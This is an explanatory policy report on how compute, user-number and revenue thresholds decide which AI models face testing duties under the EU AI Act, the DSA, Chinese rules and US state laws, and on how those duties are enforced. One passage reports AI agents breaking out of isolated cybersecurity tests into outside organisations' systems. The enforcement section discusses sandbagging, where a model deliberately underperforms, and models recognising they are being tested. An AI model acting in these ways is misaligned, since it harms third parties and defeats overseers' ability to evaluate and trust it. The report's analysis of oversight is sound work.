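The level of a compute threshold determines how many developers must test their models. That number rises every year even if the law stays the same, because developers keep training larger models. The EU has debated since 2025 whether to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but had not raised it when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

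### How many developers each threshold covers

Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list ends in mid-2025. Its largest training run is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares several possible thresholds with that run.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with Grok-3 | Developers with a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2.2 times larger | None |
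| 10^26 | 4.6 times smaller | 2 to 4 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 | 10 times smaller | 5 |
| 10^25 | 46 times smaller | 12 |
| 10^23 | 4,600 times smaller | More than 30 |

The second row gives a range because Epoch puts only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10^26, but has no figure for eight models from OpenAI and Google that may also exceed it. The last row comes from Mondaq, which reports that in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 developers of general-purpose models that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The total number of general-purpose model developers is higher, since the office wrote only to those that seemed to be behind.

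A threshold above the largest existing training run, such as 10^27 operations in mid-2025, exempts every model already in use. It suits a regulator who expects the most serious dangers to appear first in larger models, but it misses any danger in current ones. The general threshold in the American executive order of October 2023, 10^26 operations, was twice the size of that year's largest training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Developers may have had to report their plans for such models while the order was in force.

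A threshold slightly below the largest run covers the few leading companies and misses those that follow with less compute and better methods. Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and outscored Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks. A regulator could lower the threshold to cover such models, but each reduction also brings in many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts 4 known models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Small biological models could still fall below all three thresholds.

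All these counts are rough because most leading companies keep their training compute secret. Epoch often has to infer it from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore be above 10^26. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP but may have used more.

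### Why a fixed threshold covers more models every year

If the compute used for the largest training run grows fivefold each year, it grows tenfold in log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Suppose a law sets its threshold at the size of today's largest run, so that only the leading developer reaches it. Seventeen months later, any company that trains a model with a tenth of the leader's compute will reach it too. After another 17 months, a hundredth will be enough. At Epoch's estimate of 4.6-fold growth, each tenfold increase takes 18 months.

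Kumar and Manning, of the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast how many models this will bring above each threshold by the end of 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, and proceeded as follows:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in training compute in their data and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold growth, based on chip supply and spending on data centres. They gave the forecast three times the weight, a choice they call subjective.
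2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest run each year would take between about 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it, and models in the next tenfold range about 9%.
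5. They drew models at random from each size range until the compute for that range ran out, then counted how many exceeded each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

The table shows the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
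| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

On the median forecast, 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total of 165 includes models that developers have since withdrawn, so a regulator would not have to supervise all of them at once. The rules may also cover fewer models than forecast because some developers will not offer theirs in Europe and some video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify another company's model heavily enough to take on its developer's duties.

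When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, the real counts all fell within the 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Epoch's newer list is a somewhat better test. The midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25, and Epoch counted 33 in mid-2025. If all 22 doubtful models were above the threshold, the total would be 55, still within the interval for the end of 2025. Above 10^26, the midpoint is 3 or 4 models, and Epoch lists 2. The forecast was therefore on course in mid-2025, but this comparison covers only its first six months.

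Epoch's May 2025 forecast, which started from spending on the largest computing cluster, projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61, if investment levels off and only one or two companies stay at the frontier, to 528, if investment booms and spreads to more developers. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement adds less confidence than it would if they were independent.

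### A threshold tied to the largest run

A law could instead define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the existing model trained with the most compute and, for the next three months, applies the rules to every new model trained with at least a tenth as much. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A cutoff of about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 a year, and a cutoff of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. The one-tenth rule comes close to Erben and colleagues' recommendation to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

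The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest hardly changes in Kumar and Manning's forecast because they assume that compute is divided among models in much the same way every year. The actual number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2030, Epoch's three scenarios give 3, 11 and 56.

A relative threshold would also be hard for developers to plan around, because it depends on what their competitors do. Before Grok-3, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold at the next update. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25, would have been far above the threshold before the update and below it afterwards. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer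 may want to keep secret.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on the source of the risk. If a model is risky because it can do things no earlier model could, defenders have had no time to prepare, and the threshold should follow the frontier. If the risk comes from a particular ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, a model with that ability doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one. Better training methods would then be a reason to lower the threshold.

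A law could more simply keep the number of covered models roughly steady by multiplying its threshold by ten every two years. In Kumar and Manning's table, 23 models exceed 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 exceed 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 exceed 10^27 at the end of 2028. Developers would also know each threshold years in advance. But if the growth of training runs slowed, the threshold would soon be above every model, so someone would still have to check it against what developers were doing.

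### The dispute over Europe's 10^25

When the Commission changes the threshold by delegated act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Article 51 gives more efficient hardware and better algorithms as examples of developments that could make a change necessary. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, which favours a higher threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which favours a lower one.

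The rule's purpose is a reason to raise the threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art. The European Commission said in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP was an initial figure, which it could update so that the threshold still singled out the most advanced models.

Industry wanted the threshold raised before the rules applied. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would cover models less capable than those the Act was meant to cover. The French and German governments also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's 2025 article for the news service MLex, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model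 threshold*.

France had a clear interest in a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would have freed Mistral from the presumption of systemic risk. Mistral is the only EU-based developer on Epoch's list, and Epoch puts its largest model at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher threshold would also have freed at least seven of the other eleven developers, including Meta, Nvidia and Huawei. No German company is on the list, so Germany was presumably thinking of models that its companies had yet to train.

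Experts who wanted strict safety rules also favoured raising the threshold. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that the independent experts who helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice asked for a higher threshold and far more staff for the AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the drafting of the safety chapter, supported revising the threshold and also giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

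The reasoning, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, is that a threshold that covered a handful of models in 2024 could cover hundreds within a few years, including less advanced ones. The statement also calls for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, which Article 52 does not guarantee.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the 10^25 threshold covered every frontier model of the time. By Epoch's estimates, raising it to 10^26 at that point would have excluded GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, unless the Commission had designated them individually.

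The Commission planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its simplification of EU digital law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, behind procedural rules for enforcement and fines, and gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If these are the criteria in Annex XIII, their low priority is hard to reconcile with the threshold review, because a higher threshold would make the Commission rely more on them to designate models individually.

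By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies. In May the Commission described the threshold as under review. Its online edition of the Act, which reflects the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

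Raising the threshold once would reduce the number of models above it only temporarily. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising it to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would cut that number from 77 to 24, but it would be back up to 81 models by the end of 2028.

### What a low threshold costs

A lower threshold gives the regulator more models to handle and less time for the ones most likely to be dangerous. The unit that evaluates models for the EU has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 new models will pass 10^25 in 2026, and that 17 will pass 10^26. Not all of them will come to the European market, but for each one that does, the staff will have to process a notification, may have to answer an objection, and will have a Model Report to read if the developer has signed the Code.

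EU law limits the burden on developers through the principle of proportionality. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) breaks the principle into three conditions. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it effectively serves a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

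A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might score far below the leading models on every general benchmark. A full programme of dangerous-capability tests would be suitable because it might reveal something. The developer could argue that it was unnecessary, because a few cheap tests would have shown that the model posed little risk. The regulator could reply that general benchmarks do not measure specific dangers. Mougán and colleagues say that regulators have little guidance on settling such arguments, because there is no established method for determining when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. The proportionality principle therefore does not yield a particular threshold, though it gives developers of weaker models a stronger case when the threshold is lower.

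Critics of European regulation also worry that companies will release their models late in Europe or not at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. The main obstacle appeared to be data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the cases.

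Delays also became less common, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied. But the Commission could not yet enforce those duties, so companies had less reason to hold a model back than they do now.

GovAI's study also covers only four of the richest developers, but the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 affects smaller companies such as Mistral too, and testing takes up a larger share of their budgets. A count of delayed releases also does not measure what a company spends on testing a model it releases on time.

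## Can user numbers or revenue serve as the trigger?

A threshold based on user numbers reflects how many people a fault in a model would reach, which training compute does not measure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 conversations, and each user has ten conversations a month. With 10,000 users, the fault produces about one dangerous answer a month. With 100 million users, it produces about 10,000, even though the model and its training compute are the same. Revenue is a much rougher guide to how many people a fault would reach, and laws use it mainly to spare small companies.

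### Business users under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission considers a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it individually as a model with systemic risk. Two of the Annex XIII criteria, as listed by the Austrian regulator RTR, concern users. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which is presumed once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

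This presumption is much weaker than the one based on compute. A model that reaches 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others and decide. The developer doesn't have to notify anyone when it reaches the figure. The wording also refers to availability rather than use, so a cloud platform with 10,000 European business customers might satisfy it by adding a model to its catalogue, even if few tried it.

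Reach alone may not justify a designation. One of the Act's recitals treats "significant impact on the internal market" due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The developer of a popular model without such capabilities could argue that the model falls outside this definition.

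### How to count a model's users

The Act does not explain how to count users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a method in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing into a chatbot or sending the model requests from their own software. They leave out people who only read an article that a model wrote, because including them would count nearly every internet user. The definition is workable, but it gives a very low figure for a model that a few journalists use to write news for millions of readers.

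The study is about the harm a biased chatbot can do when many people use it. A chatbot influences what its users read and how they see a subject, so a slight political, racial or cultural bias could shift opinion across a society if enough people use the same model, even one that is not advanced. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone cannot plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, through ordinary use rather than misuse.

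Under their proposal, every company that offers a model to users would report each month how many people had sent the model more than a set number of requests. The company would count registered users by account and other visitors by IP address, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest requiring a company to report once it has some thousands of users, which they expect would involve hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only when it had millions of users. They would start the reporting several months before setting either threshold, because little is publicly known about how many people in the EU use each model.

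The reporting duty would fall on whoever offers the model, because the developer often doesn't know how many people use it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and offer it to others. Resellers cause a similar problem with closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon offers through its Bedrock service. Suppose the developer of an open-weight model has 400,000 users on its own website. A hosting company sells access to the same model to 2,000 customers, one of which runs a homework app with 3 million users. Neither the developer nor the hosting company can count the app's users, so the app's owner would have to report them.

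Adding up the reports also introduces errors, because a person who uses the same model through three apps counts three times. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to matter little, but they have no data to test this. The total could also be too low. If companies had to report only above 5,000 users, 500 apps with 4,000 users each would leave out 2 million users. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

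Download counts and surveys are easier sources of data, but neither reliably measures how many people use a model. Download counts do not show how many people use it in a given month, and they do not exist for closed models. Surveys fail because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids some of these difficulties by counting the users of a service, whatever model it runs on. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Article 33 requires the Commission to adjust the figure if the EU's population changes by at least 5% (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), so that it corresponds to 10% of the population (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*). The AI Act has no comparable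 formula for updating its compute threshold.

Companies must update their user figures at least every six months, and the European Commission revokes a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. This keeps services near the threshold from moving in and out of the rules. Roblox, a gaming platform, had 46.6 million users, less than 4% above the threshold, when the Commission designated it in August 2026.

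The Commission designated ChatGPT on the same day, 31 August. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), it was the first chatbot to come under these rules and had 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) notes that in October 2025 OpenAI had already disclosed 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, about 15 months after that disclosure.

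Much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty over what ChatGPT is, rather than how many people use it, because a chatbot is not obviously either a platform or a search engine. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposed treating it as a hybrid. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) also calls it a hybrid, but classifies it as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. A chatbot with fewer than 45 million users might still be covered by the DSA. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into an already designated service.

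Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess the risks of the service every year, and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessments must cover risks to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. These duties concern the effects of a widely used service and do not include a set programme of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

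### China's rules on human-like services

China applies a much lower user threshold to a narrower group of services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer users continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the December 2025 draft left unclear whether the rules would cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, work assistants, educational tools and similar services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

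The draft, as Huanqiu published it, required a company to carry out a security assessment when its service had at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final text keeps both figures, and reaching either is enough, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. The monthly user figure is one 450th of the DSA's, although China has about three times as many people as the EU.

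User numbers are only one of the triggers. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company must also carry out an assessment before it launches such a service or adds human-like features to an existing one. New technology that significantly changes the service also triggers an assessment, as do risks to national security or the public interest.

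The user-number trigger can add to the launch trigger because the two assessments can draw on different evidence. The company has to report how many users it has, how old they are and how long they use the service, and how it identifies and helps users in a crisis. Before launch it has only plans for these things, but an assessment at 100,000 monthly users can draw on records to show whether the plans worked. The company assesses its own service and sends the report to the provincial internet regulator. The listed topics concern training data and user protection, and do not specifically include testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

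### What a revenue threshold exempts

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply their full duties only to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This condition exempts small firms from those duties, whether or not their models are harmless. The main argument for it is that testing costs are a heavier burden for a small company. Revenue is also easy to check because companies already calculate it for their accounts.

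However, revenue does not show how much a company can spend. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it has anything to sell. At the early 2024 prices in Clark's estimate, the training would cost about $208 million. California would still exempt the laboratory from writing a safety framework and publishing summaries of risk assessments. The same exemption applies to a developer that gives its model away and earns little from other products, however many people download it. Röttger and colleagues prefer user numbers to revenue for their reporting duty because even small companies may serve many users.

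California's revenue test also responds slowly to growth, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not face the full duties until January 2028. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. An investor that does not control the laboratory would probably not count as an affiliate.

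A law could instead exempt developers that spend less than a set amount, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. The laboratory in this example would exceed that bill's $100 million limit.

### Do these triggers come too late?

The main objection to user numbers is that a company learns them only after release, by which time a dangerous model may have done harm. The objection is strongest for a company's first successful product. ChatGPT had more than 120 million users worldwide within months of its launch, according to *Between Search and Platform*, so a regulator that checked the figures every six months could have missed most of that growth.

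The objection is weaker for models that replace an existing one. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, it knows that the new one may reach more than 100 million people in the EU. A law can use the existing service's user numbers to require an evaluation of the next model before release. The DSA's duty to assess critical new functions in advance works roughly this way, though it is unclear whether every new model would count as a critical new function. Slaughter and May point out that AI companies change their models often and have little guidance on how to do these assessments.

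A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

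A threshold based on a model's own users would not have required an evaluation of Anthropic's internal model, which had no public users. China's launch trigger would not have applied either, even to a companion service, since Latham & Watkins think internal use and research probably fall outside the Measures. A revenue threshold would have covered both companies before any release, but it would not have identified which of their models needed testing. Training compute could have identified them earliest, provided the models were above the threshold, which outsiders cannot check without the companies' compute figures.

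The incidents are much weaker evidence that a duty to test would have prevented the harm, because the models broke into outside systems during tests. Isolating the test systems better would have been more useful. A compute threshold can require such isolation before the first risky test, whereas a threshold based on user numbers would take effect too late.

### Combining the triggers

A law that applies only when a model meets two conditions covers fewer models than one that applies when a model meets either. The table applies both kinds of rule to four invented cases, using thresholds of 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue and 1 million users.

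| Case | Compute above threshold? | Revenue above threshold? | Users above threshold? | Compute and revenue | Compute or users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's unreleased model | Yes | Yes | No | Covered | Covered |
| Unreleased model from a laboratory with no sales | Yes | No | No | Exempt | Covered |
| Small model behind a start-up's popular companion app | No | No | Yes | Exempt | Covered |
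| Free open-weight model used through many apps | No | No | Yes, if the apps report their users | Exempt | Covered, if the apps report their users |

The American state laws combine compute and revenue thresholds, so their full duties would apply only in the first case. This keeps the number of regulated companies small but misses the laboratory with no sales. A rule based on either compute or user numbers would cover all four cases if the data are good enough, but it would also cover many popular services that pose little danger.

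The AI Act comes close to the second kind of rule, except that user numbers trigger duties only if the Commission decides to designate the model. The drawback is that a model designated for its reach has the same duties under Article 55 as one with the most advanced capabilities. Röttger and colleagues consider red-teaming and the protection of model weights relevant mainly to frontier capabilities, although they think the general duties to assess and reduce risks could also cover bias.

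Attaching different duties to the two thresholds would make more sense. Developers above the compute threshold would test before release whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. Companies above the user threshold would study bias, emotional dependence and effects on minors, and repeat the work as their services grew. OpenAI already faces something like this division in the EU, where the AI Act applies to its models and the DSA applies to ChatGPT as a service.

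## How are AI thresholds enforced?

To enforce a testing threshold, an authority must find out which models have crossed it, check that the developers tested them properly, and penalise those that did not. In the EU, this falls to the AI Office, which has sole authority over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month.

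### Finding out that a model has crossed the threshold

The EU depends mainly on developers to report themselves. A developer that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, and failing to do so is a breach even if the model turns out to be harmless. Annex XI of the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to record training compute in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. A developer that wanted to hide a large training run would therefore have to record a false figure.

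California's SB 53 does not require developers to notify the state when they cross its compute threshold. A large developer above 10^26 operations has to publish a safety framework, so publication is the main outward sign that a company considers itself covered. If a company published nothing, the state would need evidence of its training compute to show that the law applied.

Outsiders used to be able to supply some evidence of a model's training compute from published figures, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish such figures for their leading models, so Epoch AI often has to estimate compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Epoch AI estimated a model's compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of that size in either direction would give a range from 6.8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, so the model could be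 above or below the European threshold of 10^25. Such an estimate can justify questioning the developer, but it could hardly prove a breach. Outside estimates are least useful for efficient models, whose high scores make their training runs look larger than they were.

Cloud companies have better data because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rents 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 20 days, the chips can perform at most 2.7 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and at 30% it is 8.2 × 10^24, below it. The cloud company can be sure that a customer with far fewer chips stayed below the threshold, but in a close case it would need to know the utilisation and whether the customer was training one model, training several, or answering users' requests.

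A developer can also split its training between two cloud companies, and neither would see the whole run. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company sees the training. A chip manufacturer knows how many chips it sold to such a developer, but not how the developer used them.

These limits may matter less than the lack of any duty on cloud or chip companies to report. The 2023 US executive order was meant to make cloud companies report certain foreign customers, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Neither requirement took effect. The AI Act does not require cloud or chip companies to report training runs, although such reports could help the Commission check what developers tell it.

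The AI Office can also learn from people inside the companies. It has opened a whistleblower tool for anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, including contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes it as a secure inbox through which people can anonymously report in any EU language, track their report and answer follow-up questions. An engineer who has seen the training logs could resolve questions about a model's training compute that outside estimates leave open. However, the engineer would have to know about the European rules and be willing to take the risk of reporting, and many of the engineers concerned work in the United States.

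Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel under Article 89 of the Act. They can report missing documentation, for example, but they usually know no more about the model's training compute than the public does. Members of the public cannot use the AI Office's general complaint tool for such complaints, because it does not cover model developers' duties.

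### How the Commission can check the tests

Once the Commission knows that a model is above the threshold, it has three main powers, and each goes further than the one before.

- **Article 91: request information.** The Commission can ask for the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Mondaq lists what a request must contain: its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
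- **Article 92: evaluate the model.** The AI Office can test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient. It can also investigate a model in the systemic-risk class for dangers at the level of the Union, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.
- **Article 93: request measures.** The Commission can require a developer to comply with the documentation rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

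Suppose a developer reports that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and the AI Office thinks the tests were too easy. The office would first ask for the test questions, the results and the token budget. If this information did not resolve its doubts, it could run harder tests. The Commission could demand new safeguards under Article 93 only if these tests raised serious concern. This protects developers from orders based on suspicion, but it means the Commission must be able to carry out a convincing evaluation of its own before it can have a risk reduced.

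The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before each step. Mondaq reports that when the AI Office is the sole supervisor of an AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, the Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people there.

### What access evaluators should have

Article 92 entitles the Commission to access a model through an API, the interface that software uses to send it requests, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the law firm CMS, the draft implementing rules that the Commission published in March 2026 extended this to model weights and hosting infrastructure. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is the fullest published response in favour of stricter rules, and came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit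 that works on large-scale risks from technology. It welcomed the breadth of the access, which also included everything the developer's own employees could see.

An evaluator who can only send questions through an API may miss sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Evaluators who have the weights can examine what happens inside the model as it answers. The draft also let the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, since a developer that could see the test questions might adjust the model to suit them.

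Uuk wanted the rules to also guarantee access to two versions of a model, one with its safeguards and one without. If the released version refuses every question about making a pathogen, testing it shows that the refusals work, but not how much the model could tell someone who bypassed them. The draft also set no length for evaluations. Uuk recommended more time for systemic-risk models, because thorough tests take longer to design when models may recognise that they are being tested.

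Uuk's response does not discuss the risk that broad access could lead to theft of a model's weights. The weights are what a thief would want most, and Article 55 requires developers to protect them. Each copy sent to a regulator or an outside expert is another that could be stolen. Letting evaluators work on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk, provided the developer could not watch the tests.

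Uuk also thought the draft's test of an expert's independence was too weak. The test covered formal ties over the previous 12 months, including ownership and contracts, but not research funding, free computing time or seats on advisory boards. The draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Applying such a standard immediately would exclude many of the few people able to do the work, so Uuk proposed overlooking past ties to developers until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards.

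He also objected that the draft did not require the Commission to publish even a summary of what an evaluation found, so outsiders could not judge whether the testing rules were working. Another objection was that the draft did not treat a complaining company's identity as confidential, although a company that builds its products on a model could lose access to that model if the developer learned of the complaint.

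The EU's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets the rules for these proceedings. Its recitals cover business secrets and time limits for imposing and collecting fines. The draft had set both limits at five years.

### Fines and withdrawal from the market

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that would be 30% of its annual turnover, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

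Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum is lower than under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%). Lawfare says the ceiling falls to 1% or €7.5 million when a developer ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation. Mondaq applies the full 3% to these cases, which matches Article 101's single ceiling for all of them. The lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to companies that give authorities false information about AI systems. A lower ceiling could make it harder for the Commission to check tests, because a developer with damaging results might find it cheaper to refuse access.

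Removing a model from the market could cost a developer more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. A withdrawal order would work well against a model available only through its developer's service, but much less well against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

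Penalties in the American states are far smaller. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General enforces the amended RAISE Act, which has a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the European ceiling would be about $60 million. California's $1 million is about 1% of what Clark estimated it cost to train a model with 10^26 operations in early 2024. Several violations could add up to more, but a company might still lose less by paying fines for a late test than by postponing a release, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

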